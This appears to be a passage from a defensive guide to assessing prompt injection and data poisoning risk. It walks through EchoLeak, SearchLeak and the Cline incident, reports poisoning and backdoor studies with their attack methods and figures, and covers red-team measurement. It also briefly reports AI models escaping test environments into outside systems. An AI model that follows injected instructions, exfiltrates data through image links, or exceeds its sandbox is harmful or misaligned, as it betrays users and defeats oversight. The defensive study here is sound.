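The saved attachment may deserve a higher rating than the email, because a malicious file in a shared folder threatens every employee whose search brings it up, possibly for years, while a malicious email threatens the person who received it.

The morning summary is also dangerous, because it takes in every new message, so an attacker's email is certain to reach the model along with the confidential ones. An attacker who relies on a user's question instead has to write an email that the search will select, since the search retrieves only the most relevant passages.

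The vendor can make several repairs with little effort. It can stop the screen from loading outside images, which is the only way data can leave without any action from the user. It can also remove the summary feature's access to tools and the email connector's unused permission to send messages. To get data out, an attacker would then need a user to click a link or send a draft.

These repairs don't stop a fraudster whose email plants a false bank account number. That attack doesn't need private data or a way to send data out, because the employee reads the number in the AI's answer and makes the payment. The vendor should list it separately so that readers don't assume the repairs covered it.

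### EchoLeak, from entry to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the document assistant, since it answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give a detailed account of the flaw, whose number in the public catalogue of security flaws is CVE-2025-32711. The attack had four stages:

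1. **Entry.** The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the message read like an ordinary request to its recipient and got through.
2. **Retrieval.** The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot pulled the email into its input along with internal documents.
3. **Obedience.** Following the email, Copilot put sensitive details into a web address in its answer and didn't mention the email as a source. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary outside links but missed a less common way of writing them.
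4. **Exit.** The web address was for an image, so the employee's software tried to load it without a click. The software blocked images from unapproved sites. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and this service carried the data to the attacker's server.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

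According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing this style of link and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in certain contexts. These options restore a real boundary, but Copilot may miss relevant information, such as a supplier's latest price.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from an AI system in production. "First" is debatable, since Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen products from April 2023 onwards. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave the system. That is a sound repair, but the model still follows the attacker's instructions, so another attacker needs only to find a different route to take data out.

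That happened to Copilot about a year later. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search (CVE-2026-42824). The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) explains that the attacker's instructions were in the part of a genuine Microsoft link that normally holds the user's search. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. The image request was sent before Microsoft's output filter had run, and this time Bing was the approved service that passed on the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and again reported no sign of misuse.

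SearchLeak also shows why the last row of the document assistant's table has a condition. Copilot received the attacker's words as the user's own search, so a safeguard that treats only emails and documents as untrusted wouldn't have caught them. A vendor whose product accepts questions through links should list those links as untrusted text.

### Cline, where somebody used the access

Researchers found both Copilot flaws before any known attacker did, but Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, was attacked. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), on 21 December 2025 the company set up an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

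The agent's own permissions let it read Cline's code but not change it, and gave it no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. But it shared a store of temporary files with the program that built Cline's nightly releases, and that program did have the credentials. An attacker could hide instructions in the title of a bug report, use the agent to tamper with the shared files and wait for the nightly program to load them.

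The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act on it until he published his findings on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed credential active. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. This version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data.

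According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the stolen credentials could have let a more ambitious attacker send malicious code to many of Cline's more than five million users. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, also mentions suspicious failures in the nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, though it isn't clear who caused them.

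An assessor who checked only for direct access to private data could have approved the agent. For each tool, the assessor should also ask what other programs read the files or records that the tool can change. Cline has since stopped using the shared store wherever publishing credentials are involved. It says any such automation in future will be read-only and unable to run commands.

### How much the incident record reveals

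Few cases of harm have been documented so far. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This explanation is plausible but hard to check. Victims may also fail to notice an attack. The EchoLeak email, for example, contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email.

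Attackers are certainly trying prompt injection. One example Barracuda described in October 2026 was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. This is almost the same as the attack on the document assistant. Barracuda's research also covered a live phishing campaign with hidden instructions for AI assistants, but the company didn't say how widespread it was. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

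A vendor that has never recorded a prompt injection incident should check whether its logs would show one before rating the likelihood as low on that basis.

### Controls an assessor may credit

When judging how much a control reduces risk, an assessor needs to know whether it still works after the model has followed injected instructions. Least privilege and human approval can limit the damage at that point, while input filters and model training only make it less likely that the model will follow the instructions.

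| Control | What it reduces | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters | The number of malicious messages that reach the model | False alarms on harmless messages |
| Model training | The chance that the model obeys injected text | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
| Least privilege | The harm an obedient model can do | Features that need the missing permission |
| Human approval | The chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Users' time and patience |
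| Separating planning from untrusted content | The power of injected text to choose actions | Tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says |

**Input filters** deserve the least credit. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. Even at that rate, if each differently worded email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (the manipulation of people), so they may contain no suspicious string for a filter to catch.

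Removing invisible text before the model sees it is a better use of a filter. This blocks the white-on-white email without having to detect intent, but an attacker can still write the same instruction in visible text. The drawbacks are small, although some invisible characters have legitimate uses, for example in Persian spelling.

**Model training** has improved resistance to injection. OpenAI trained a new model for the Atlas agent against attacks that its own automated testing had discovered. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and in June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan. But the instructions for Cline's agent named Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, and Snyk reports that in Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's code, Claude followed the planted instruction every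 time. The vendor should count training as a protection only for the model version it uses, and should base that judgment on test attacks against its own product. Developers can also mark outside text as data, which David C says makes injection harder.

Greater caution can make a model less useful. In separate cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

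**Least privilege** means giving the model only the permissions that its task requires. NIST's attack taxonomy and OWASP both advise designers to plan for injections that succeed. OWASP would limit both what the model may do and where its output may go. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the document assistant couldn't search any private files after reading a stranger's email. The protection would be strong, but customers bought the assistant partly to compare their suppliers' emails with their own contracts. The vendor could reasonably apply the rule to the morning summary, which doesn't need to search anything, and accept more risk when a user asks a question.

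**Human approval** works best when the harm is obvious. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a planted email made an agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. Almost anyone asked to approve that letter would have stopped it, but far fewer people would notice a wrong digit in a bank account number, especially after approving many other requests that day. Barracuda recommends approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, which keeps the number of requests down. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and content, drawn from the system by ordinary code, because a summary by the model could contain the attacker's wording.

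**Separating planning from untrusted content** is the most ambitious of these controls. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the latest invoice from this supplier, extract the total and put it in a draft to the finance team". A second model, which has no tools, processes the invoice. Ordinary code carries out the plan and treats the second model's output as data. The invoice can't add a step or change the recipient because the plan was complete before the second model processed it. David C cites 2025 work on CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this kind of protection.

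The separation makes open-ended requests difficult. For example, the system can't usefully plan how to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" until a model has read the inbox. The separation also doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true, so a malicious invoice can still supply a false total. An assessor can treat the separation as preventing unauthorised actions on the paths where the vendor has built it, but not as preventing deception.

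Monitoring adds some protection to all of these. David C advises logging enough of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to identify suspicious activity, and watching especially for failed calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. The logs will contain customers' private text, so the vendor needs to protect them as carefully as the files.

David C suggests that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains with every control in place, it may not be a good use for a language model. The document assistant's vendor could apply this to bank details alone. When a user asks where to send a payment, ordinary code could look up the supplier in the customer's accounting system and display the account number, without using the model to find or write it.

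## Assessing exposure to data poisoning

Data poisoning can affect a model's output long after the attacker's text has been deleted, whereas a prompt injection works only while the text is in the model's input. A model can learn from a support ticket in January and repeat its bad advice in September, even if the vendor deleted the ticket in March. An assessor therefore has to ask what went into the model and its document stores over months or years, and other companies hold many of those records.

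### Where poison can enter

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it web pages. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples. Some developers also train on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer uses its scores to train the first model. Poisoned data can also enter a retrieval store, such as the document assistant's search index, or an agent's memory, where it saves notes for later sessions.

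| Entrance | Who could write to it | How long the effect lasts | What the vendor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anyone who can publish on the web | Until later training wears it away or the provider replaces the model | Usually nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever writes or supplies the examples | Until the vendor replaces the fine-tuned model | Every example, if the vendor kept them |
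| Human feedback | Paid raters, and users if the product collects ratings | Until the developer replaces the model | The vendor's own ratings, but not the provider's |
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose documents end up in it | Until someone deletes the document and its copy in the index | Every document, if the customer allows it |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Until someone deletes the note | Every note, if the product shows or logs them |

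Pre-training, fine-tuning and feedback change the model itself, so nobody can simply delete the poison afterwards. For fine-tuning, *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) calls it "currently unknown" how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model. For feedback, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which a backdoor planted in the reward model passed its trigger's effect into the main model. The document assistant doesn't learn from feedback, but if its vendor added thumbs-up buttons and trained on the results, every user would gain a small influence over the model.

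A poisoned document or memory is easier to remove, though someone has to find it first, as with the CoSnitch flaw in Copilot's memory. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, mention earlier research that planted backdoors in agents through their memory or retrieval store, but say such attacks need access that ordinary web users don't have. An attacker doesn't need that access to poison the document assistant, because its index takes in any attachment that the customer's staff save. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that injection through retrieved content is often more pressing than poisoned training data for products already in use. This is a reasonable starting point for most vendors, but a vendor that trains on text from strangers has more reason than most to worry about both.

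### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controlled. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage of the data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models generally trained on proportionally more text.

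The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger is enough for a reader to notice, and these models showed rises of more than 200.

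For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A provider's assurance that 99.99% of its data comes from trusted sources is therefore not very reassuring. The other 0.01% of the study's largest dataset could have held about 15,000 such documents.

The study doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a commercial product. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, since someone who was sure of getting one web page in could just make it longer.

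Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to a vendor's situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, on a mix of harmless and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With Llama, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned ones worked, so a vendor can't count on diluting poison by adding more tickets. But the researchers wrote both the request and the answer in each poisoned example, whereas a stranger who files a ticket writes only the customer's side.

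### Getting poison into a provider's data

Anyone can post a comment under a news article, and a program can post thousands. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Then they replaced the real comments with poison in saved copies of the pages and processed the copies as a developer would. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for language, quality and other features. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

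0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 posts, if every site accepted them.

Many sites wouldn't let an attacker add poisoned text, because they require a login or block spam. The researchers didn't test this on live sites, to avoid harming them. They also used the filters of a single open dataset, Dolma 3, and a commercial provider's filters might let through more poisoned text or less. The same method ruled out advertisements as a route, because the page text that the crawler saves doesn't include the text of adverts.

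### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pre-training, a provider trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Poisoned web data matters to a customer only if its effects survive this further training, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that the effects of their pre-training attacks didn't survive, but they tested smaller models and a simpler form of later training than many providers use.

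Graf and colleagues got a similar result with weaker poison. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments praising one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction training. In the smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained, so the larger models lost more of the effect.

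Hu and colleagues found that size had the opposite effect. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again with poison making up 0.1% of the text, and then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison trained the models to download a script from a certain web address and run it when a file path contains the word "anthropic". The attack succeeded on 92.7% of test requests with the largest model and 13.1% with the smallest. On ordinary requests the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents in tests of general ability.

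The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, so the 92.7% figure doesn't mean that the agent obeys the attacker nine times out of ten. An agent with an independent 8% chance of producing the command at each attempt would score about 93% on this measure. Even an 8% chance is alarming for a product that handles thousands of requests a day.

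The wording of the poison may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues got their high figure from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When they wrote the same rule as sample conversations, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of requests. They suggest that later training can more easily overwrite a habit of responding than correct a belief. Graf and colleagues' comments all consisted of a question and its answer, so they may have been the kind of poison that later training removes.

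The trigger also made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues used a string of rare punctuation marks instead of a file path, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4% in a single training run.

All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Hu and colleagues put their poisoned data directly into the training set. They also leave open whether planted behaviour that adapts to its surroundings could last as well as one fixed command. The document assistant can't run commands, so this attack would fail against it, but a planted rule about which bank account to put in a draft might succeed.

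### False facts without a trigger

Some poisoned data works without a trigger because the attacker wants the model to be wrong for everyone. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data increased the model's harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, and NYU Langone, whose researchers led the study, says the most popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

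This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the prompts to draw out harmful answers, so the study doesn't estimate how often a patient using a real product would receive one. It does give an assessor grounds to reject a vendor's benchmark scores as proof of clean training data, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also found this.

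Alber and colleagues had more success checking the answers. They compared each one with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical facts and the relations between them. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Few vendors have a knowledge graph for their subject, but many could list the few facts that matter most. For example, the document assistant's vendor could use ordinary code to hold back any answer that tells a user to turn off two-step login.

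### Searching a finished model for backdoors

An assessor who cannot access the training data can only examine the model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested ways of finding the triggers. They assumed that the defender has the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

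The simplest method of finding the planted trigger worked best. The researchers added about 24,000 words and word fragments, one at a time, to a set of test prompts and ranked them by how often each caused the misbehaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three other methods that were more sophisticated used the model's gradients to construct a trigger. They never found the planted one and instead produced strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks.

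Even in the successful search, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, help that a real defender wouldn't have. A defender can try each token in a model's vocabulary individually, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases. Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. In one *ToxScreen* attack, the model turned negative whenever a conversation concerned a particular person, however the user referred to him.

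False alarms are also common. In one model the researchers trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates caused the error, so the error did not distinguish the real trigger from the others. Also measuring how each candidate affects the model's weights removed most of the false alarms. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though they think it is suspicious in itself if almost anything can jailbreak a model.

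In their results, some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, differed by up to 10% from those of clean models with otherwise matching training. This is a partial exception to the poor record of benchmarks. An assessor can treat such a difference as a reason to investigate, but a normal score doesn't mean the model is clean.

### Rating a model that the vendor can't inspect

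The document assistant's vendor has neither the weights nor the pre-training data of the model it rents, so it can't run even the simple search from *ToxScreen*. It still has to include an entry for data poisoning in the risk register.

Many vendors would rate their exposure to data poisoning as "low", but a vendor that rents its model doesn't know enough to justify that rating. There is a case for it, since thousands of companies may rent the same model, and an attacker who wanted to reach this vendor's customers could easily send them an email with hidden instructions instead. But a widely used model is also a more valuable target. Poisoning is designed to stay hidden and red teams rarely find it, so the lack of a known incident is weak evidence that the model is safe.

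The vendor knows much more about impact than about likelihood, so it should rate them separately. A backdoored model can do only what its tools and outputs allow, so the assessor can reuse the paths traced for prompt injection and count the same controls for limiting damage. Hu and colleagues similarly regard checking an agent's actions before it carries them out as the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

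The vendor depends on the provider's answers to judge how likely poisoning is. It can ask about two measures that Graf and colleagues propose: treating readers' comments differently from the main text of a page, and comparing saved copies of a page over time to catch text added later. The vendor should also ask who could alter the data between collection and training, whether the provider has searched this version of the model for backdoors, and whether it would tell customers if it found poisoning in a model they were already using.

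An outside auditor's test of the exact model version that the vendor uses is good evidence, within the limits of current detection methods. A provider's own description of its filters is weaker, and a statement that it "takes data quality seriously" is not evidence. Provenance records, which trace each dataset to its source and log every change, help the provider find and remove a source that turns out to be bad. They can't establish that a source was honest, because a record may correctly name the web page that a false claim came from.

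The provider will often answer only in general terms. The vendor should then record the likelihood as unknown and explain why. A hypothetical entry for the document assistant might read: "Backdoor in the provider's model. Likelihood: unknown. The provider's March security paper describes how it filters training data but mentions no search for backdoors. Worst case: a misleading answer or draft for any user. We will ask again before we renew in June." Like any other entry, it needs an owner and a date, or it will stay in the register unchanged for years. It belongs under the supplier risk categories in CSF 2.0.

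A board can't easily compare a likelihood rated "unknown" with one rated "medium". The vendor can help by stating what it would do if the likelihood turned out to be high. If it would remove the drafting tool, the board can consider whether the tool is worth keeping now.

A vendor that downloads an open model can also search the weights for backdoors and compare the file's hash with the one the publisher lists. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A match shows that the vendor received the file the publisher released, but that file may itself contain a backdoor, and the vendor's own fine-tuning won't necessarily remove it.

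### Controls for the support tickets

The vendor has no such excuse for the support tickets, because it holds all of them. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) assumes the attacker is an outsider who supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data and can't alter the training process. A fraudster who files tickets is in nearly the same position. A small part may be enough, since *Be Kind, Rewrite* cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. In the vendor's last batch of 40,000 tickets, 0.1% would be 40 tickets, which one person could write in a day.

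Reading a random sample is a poor way to find the 40 poisoned tickets. If staff read 500 of the 40,000 tickets, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and a single ticket about an error code would look harmless. The vendor needs checks that direct people to the tickets most likely to do damage.

The first control is source approval, which means deciding whose text may enter the training data. The vendor could accept tickets only from the registered addresses of paying customers. This excludes strangers, though a fraudster could pay for an account or break into one. The vendor could also train the model to write only what support staff wrote, using the customer's words as context. The attacker would then have to get an employee to repeat the false advice. This could still happen if a busy employee closed a ticket with "customer reports that turning off two-step login fixed this".

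The next step is to check for outliers. A program can look for bursts of similar tickets, new accounts that file many of them, and links to unfamiliar sites. For the attack with the made-up error code, the vendor can use an even simpler check and compare every error code in the tickets with the list of codes its software can produce. Staff should also read every ticket whose solution weakens a security setting, changes payment details or installs software. In a batch of 40,000 there might be 600 of these, which would take one person a few days to read.

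*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that filtering training data by quality can remove most poisoned examples, but the attacks in this literature are getting harder to spot. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses an emotional writing style as the trigger, so a filter has no strange word to find. Support tickets are full of emotional writing and of genuine serial numbers that look like odd strings, so a strict filter would throw away much of what the vendor wants the model to learn.

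Once staff have approved the batch, the vendor should calculate its hash and have the approver digitally sign the hash. The engineer checks the hash and signature before uploading the data to the provider. These checks detect any changes made to the tickets after the review, including changes by an employee. They don't detect poisoned tickets that the reviewers missed, because the hash and signature will still be valid.

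The vendor can also compare the new model with a clean version. *ToxScreen* assumes the defender has no clean version, but a vendor that does its own fine-tuning has at least the provider's original model and can often train a second copy without the doubtful tickets. An engineer asks both models the same questions and reads the answers that differ, concentrating on logins, payments and downloads. The questions should include every error code and product name in the batch, in case one of them is a trigger. Training a second copy costs about as much as training the first, so a small vendor might do it only when the earlier checks have found something.

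If poisoned tickets get into the training data anyway, the practical remedy is to replace the model with an earlier one that was not trained on them, because there is no dependable way to remove a backdoor. The vendor must therefore keep its old models and a record of which tickets each was trained on. The provider may also retire the underlying model, so the vendor should ask how long the old versions will keep working. If a poisoned document gets into the search index, the vendor must delete it, rebuild the index and use the logs to find out which users received answers based on the document.

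Earlier batches need the same review because the current model was trained on them. If the vendor has deleted those tickets, perhaps to comply with a privacy rule, it can't check them and should record this as another unknown. It could avoid the problem in future by keeping a copy with customers' personal details removed.

Finally, the assessor should ask whether the vendor needs to train on tickets at all. The assistant could instead look up answers in help articles that support staff have written and checked. The assistant might be slower to pick up the way customers describe their problems, but if an article turned out to be wrong, an employee could correct it the same day.

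## Turning red-team findings into assessment evidence

An assessor who has traced the paths on the diagram knows where an attack could happen, but not how often it would work. Red teaming can measure that for prompt injection. The vendor then has to record the result in the risk register, along with the details needed to interpret it. This section again uses the document assistant as its example, with invented figures.

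### Setting the goal and the rules

The vendor has already listed the threat of a fraudster who emails a false bank account number. To test it, the vendor needs a goal more specific than "try to inject the assistant", so that two observers would agree on whether an attempt had succeeded. The testers agree to send one email to an employee of a test customer. The attempt succeeds if the employee later asks where to pay a certain supplier's invoice and the assistant gives the testers' account number without a warning.

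The last condition matters because the assistant sometimes shows the number and adds that the email looks suspicious. A program that searches the answers for the number would count that as a success, so a person has to read every answer the program flags.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as a successful attack. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences in AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. To score, an attacker had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's. The paper's main results count the attacker's task alone. Requiring both tasks can only lower the success rate, but it identifies the attacks that a user is least likely to notice, because the user also got what they asked for.

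The rules of the test should be written down before it starts. They cover the accounts the testers may use, the systems they must leave alone, the dates, and who can stop the test. The document assistant's testers get a copy of the product with an invented customer's email and files. They may send email to it but may not log in to the vendor's servers.

The copy needs the same permissions as the live product and no connection to anything real. Even experienced companies have failed to isolate their tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models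 and datasets. The document assistant could do far less damage than those models, which were taking hacking tests. But its email connector has an unused permission to send messages, so the testers should block outgoing email before they start.

### Recording the finding

The testers write 20 different emails and try each one ten times. They start a new session for every attempt and delete the previous email from the search index, since a leftover email could affect the next result. Of the 200 attempts, 14 reach the goal.

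A second tester then builds a fresh copy of the product and, working only from the written record, repeats the most successful email 50 times. It succeeds 41 times. If all 50 attempts had failed, the vendor should still have kept the finding open, because the first tester's attempts had succeeded. The most likely explanation would be that the record was missing something, such as another email in the same inbox.

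| What the finding records | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Product and model | Document assistant 4.2, with the model fine-tuned in January |
| Entry point | Incoming email, retrieved when a user asks a question |
| Permissions | Search email and files with the user's access, save a draft |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters, both on |
| Attempts | 200, using 20 emails |
| Successes | 14, from three of the emails |
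| Reproduction | 41 of 50, by a second tester using the best email |
| Harm reached | The user saw a false account number with no warning |
| Owner | The head of the search team |
| Evidence | All emails, model inputs and answers, in a restricted folder |

The entry point deserves its own line because a model can resist an attack in one place and follow it in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the provider's report on how it tested the model, says the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Outside those tests, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the changes in behaviour. If the document assistant's vendor switched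 to this model because of its results on web pages, the switch could increase the risk to employees who copy a supplier's email into the question box.

A red-team finding can also be attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic's classifiers pass some requests for Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports one coding test in which the older model produced 95% of the valid responses. A vendor that rents a model with this kind of fallback should record which model answered each red-team attempt.

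"Harm reached" means what the testers saw happen. In the test, the employee saw a false number and nobody paid anything. The impact rating covers how much a real customer might lose, so writing "total loss of customer funds" in this box mixes a guess with a result.

An assessment also needs to record severity separately from the success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows why. CAISI staff tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious program often worked and would do serious harm, while large-scale data theft worked much less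 often but was still serious enough to need a defence. A vendor that reports one average for all its attacks could lower its reported success rate by adding harmless tasks that the model refuses.

The owner of a red-team finding should be someone who can change the product. In many companies, the security analyst who found the problem becomes its owner by default and then spends months asking the engineers for a fix.

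### What 14 successes in 200 attempts mean

The attack success rate is 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, so the vendor should report a range. A common choice for small percentages is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.07), n is the number of attempts (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 4.2% to 11.4%. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

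An attacker can try more than once, so a 7% success rate per attempt understates the risk. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, so the attacker has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

A result of zero successes also needs a range. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that result can't rule out a rate near 1.5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit. At 1.5%, a fraudster who sent one email to each of 1,000 customers could expect about 15 successes. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

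### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no result depends on another, but the testers' records show otherwise. One email succeeded nine times out of ten, a second four times, and a third once, while the other 17 never worked.

An attacker who picked one of the 20 emails at random and sent it ten times would therefore succeed at least once about 13% of the time, rather than 52%. One who already knew the best email would almost certainly succeed. The Wilson interval is also too narrow, because the success rate varies so much between emails that the 200 attempts carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. A rough corrected interval runs from 2% to 22%. The vendor would have learned more about the general rate by trying 200 different emails once each. Repetition is still useful for measuring how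 reliably a particular email works. For the best email, the second tester's 82% is a fairer estimate than the original nine out of ten, because the testers had picked that email for its high score.

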